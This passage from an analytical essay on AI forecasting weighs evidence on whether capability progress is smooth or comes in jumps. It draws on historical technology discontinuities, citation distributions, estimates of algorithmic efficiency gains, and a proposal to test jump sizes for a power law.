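*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted a milder slowdown. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) quickly because it started from a small share of their compute. Once it takes up a large share, the compute spent on it can grow only about as fast as total compute.

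### Jumps in other technologies

In Ge and colleagues' model, continued progress depends on how often breakthroughs as large as reasoning arrive. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length, book production and the power of explosives.

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years it put progress ahead of the earlier trend. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, that gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump was worth 95 years. The study found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Nuclear weapons advanced energy per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable advanced message speed by about 2,000 years.

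The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 jumps, and 14 of the 39 large ones, to be clear departures from an established trend. The others followed sparse or irregular data, where an unexpected result means little. The 14 clear large jumps came from only ten events, because one event can affect several trends. On average, these jumps made up 14% of all the progress in a trend.

The selection of cases also exaggerates how common jumps are. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, then chose cases partly for how likely they seemed to contain a jump. It treats the frequencies it found as loose upper limits for similar technologies.

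If the jumps followed a power law, the counts of 88 and 39 would imply an extremely heavy tail, with an exponent of about 0.35. Much of this comes from dividing each jump by the earlier rate of progress, which makes even a modest advance enormous if little had happened before it. The assumed trend also matters. The weight of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows six jumps relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a curve that grows faster than an exponential.

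AI time horizons show the same effect. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That gain equals nearly ten years of progress on a straight line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. If the trend instead doubles every four months, Claude Opus 4.6 was only about three months ahead of it.

AI Impacts examined two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy at recognising images, and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. For image recognition, it compared AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning in 2012, with the previous two years of competition results. An earlier review by Katja Grace, described in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), also found that better algorithms for chess, Go and several kinds of computation mostly brought small improvements, which formed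 a fairly smooth curve over the years.

### Hanson's citation test

The economist Robin Hanson proposed an indirect test of whether AI research is unusually "lumpy", meaning that a few large advances provide most of the progress. He argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that larger advances attract more citations, so citations should be distributed more unequally in a lumpier field. He cited a study showing that nearly all disciplines have the same distribution, close to a lognormal, once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected machine learning to have a similar distribution.

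Hanson was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used no human knowledge of the game and still improved on its predecessors. Hanson argued that one large advance is little evidence about the distribution of advances, just as one large earthquake is little evidence about earthquakes in general. He would take two large advances in a row more seriously.

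Citations may be a poor measure of the size of an advance. Researchers are more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations, so a paper gains citations roughly in proportion to the number it has. This process could produce the same distribution of citations in every field, however large the advances were. Hanson also conceded that citations might depend only on an advance's rank within its field. In that case, a field that progresses through a few large advances would have the same citation distribution as one that progresses through many small ones. He suggested data on the value of patents as a more direct test.

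A reader raised a different objection, that a steady stream of small advances can produce one large jump in what a technology can do. Many of the improvements that led to the first nuclear bomb had no effect on explosive yield by themselves, but together they took it from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT.

### How much came from a few innovations

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of individual advances in language-model training. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

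The first experiments compared small models trained with and without particular innovations. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute, and all of them together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but models with all the changes were only 7.9 times as efficient.

They then repeated some comparisons at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so they extrapolated it to the compute of notable models in 2023.

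| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other innovations together | 2.6 times | 12% |

The total is about 3,360, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data could explain part of that gap. The extrapolation is also long, since the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% either way, the two largest changes still made up most of the log gain. Their study stops in 2023, so it omits reasoning, which another analysis estimated to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

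Algorithmic progress can be this concentrated without causing a sudden jump in capability. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and it grew as developers trained larger models. Comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would therefore have shown years of steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody had invented anything after 2017.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this with a deliberately extreme formula:

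capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A = 10 and T = 5, capability is 25. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until compute grows, so even a huge algorithmic discovery raises capability no faster than new chips allow. The paper also suggests another reason for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale precisely because compute was growing. If it had not been, they might have found others.

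*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that compute contributed more than algorithms at the frontier, where shared algorithmic progress improved efficiency by only a factor of 7.5. Algorithms mattered far more for weaker models, where the compute needed to reach a modest level of performance fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The study mostly leaves out reasoning models.

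### Do capability jumps follow a power law?

Runchey's *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* (May 2026) proposes that forecasters study the distribution of jumps before arguing about which curve fits the trend. His model is the physicist Per Bak's sandpile. Grains fall on a pile one at a time, and its sides steepen until most grains cause little or no sliding and a few cause an avalanche. Avalanche sizes follow a power law, and the same process produces both small and large ones. An observer can estimate how often large avalanches occur but can't predict the next one.

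If capability jumps follow a bell curve, progress has a typical step size, so fitting a trend makes sense. If they follow a power law, rare large jumps account for most progress, and forecasters should estimate the probability of such jumps instead of extending a trend. A lognormal or another heavy-tailed distribution would suggest another process, such as multiplicative growth.

Runchey sets four requirements for a test: at least a few hundred jumps, sizes that span two or three factors of ten, jumps that come from the same kind of process, and a unit that means the same thing at every size. He considers three sources of data.

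| Data | Number | Range | Uniformity | Stable unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New records on benchmarks | Thousands | Probably enough | No | No |
| Largest gain per doubling of compute | 25–30 since about 2010 | Wide only across different eras | Only within one era | Better, if the benchmarks stay the same |
| New abilities that reach ordinary users | About a dozen | Wide, but nobody can measure it | Unclear | No |

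Benchmark records fail as a measure of capability gains because the size of a gain depends on the benchmark's age. Models that score 30% on a new benchmark can still gain many points, but once they score 95%, they can gain at most five. Runchey mentions a correction that stretches the top of the scale, but points out that every correction adds its own assumptions.

Counting the largest gain per doubling of compute avoids part of this problem but leaves too few observations. The networks of the 1980s, the image-recognition models of the 2010s and today's Transformers turn compute into capability in different ways, so their gains don't belong in one sample. The Transformer era has had only about 15 to 30 frontier training runs.

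New abilities that reach users, such as those released with ChatGPT, are the capability gains closest to what people care about. But ranking them by market value would give a different order than ranking them by their effect on productivity, and there is no standard unit for how much each one changed the world.

Runchey does not consider the ECI, which corrects for difficulty across many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's 17 records give 16 gains between 0.3 and 8.7 points, which are too few and cover too narrow a range to meet his requirements. Eight of the gains are below two points, while every interval Epoch AI published for these models is at least 3.9 points wide.

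The 16 gains show no sign of a heavy tail. Their mean is 3.1 points and their standard deviation is 2.5, whereas the two are equal in an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The largest gain, from GPT-3.5, makes up 17% of the total. That share would typically be 21% if the gains followed an exponential distribution and about 30% if they followed Zipf's law. With so few gains, chance could easily account for these differences.

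This result holds only for gains measured in ECI points. If those gains are exponentially distributed, the same gains expressed as multiples of the time horizon follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.3.
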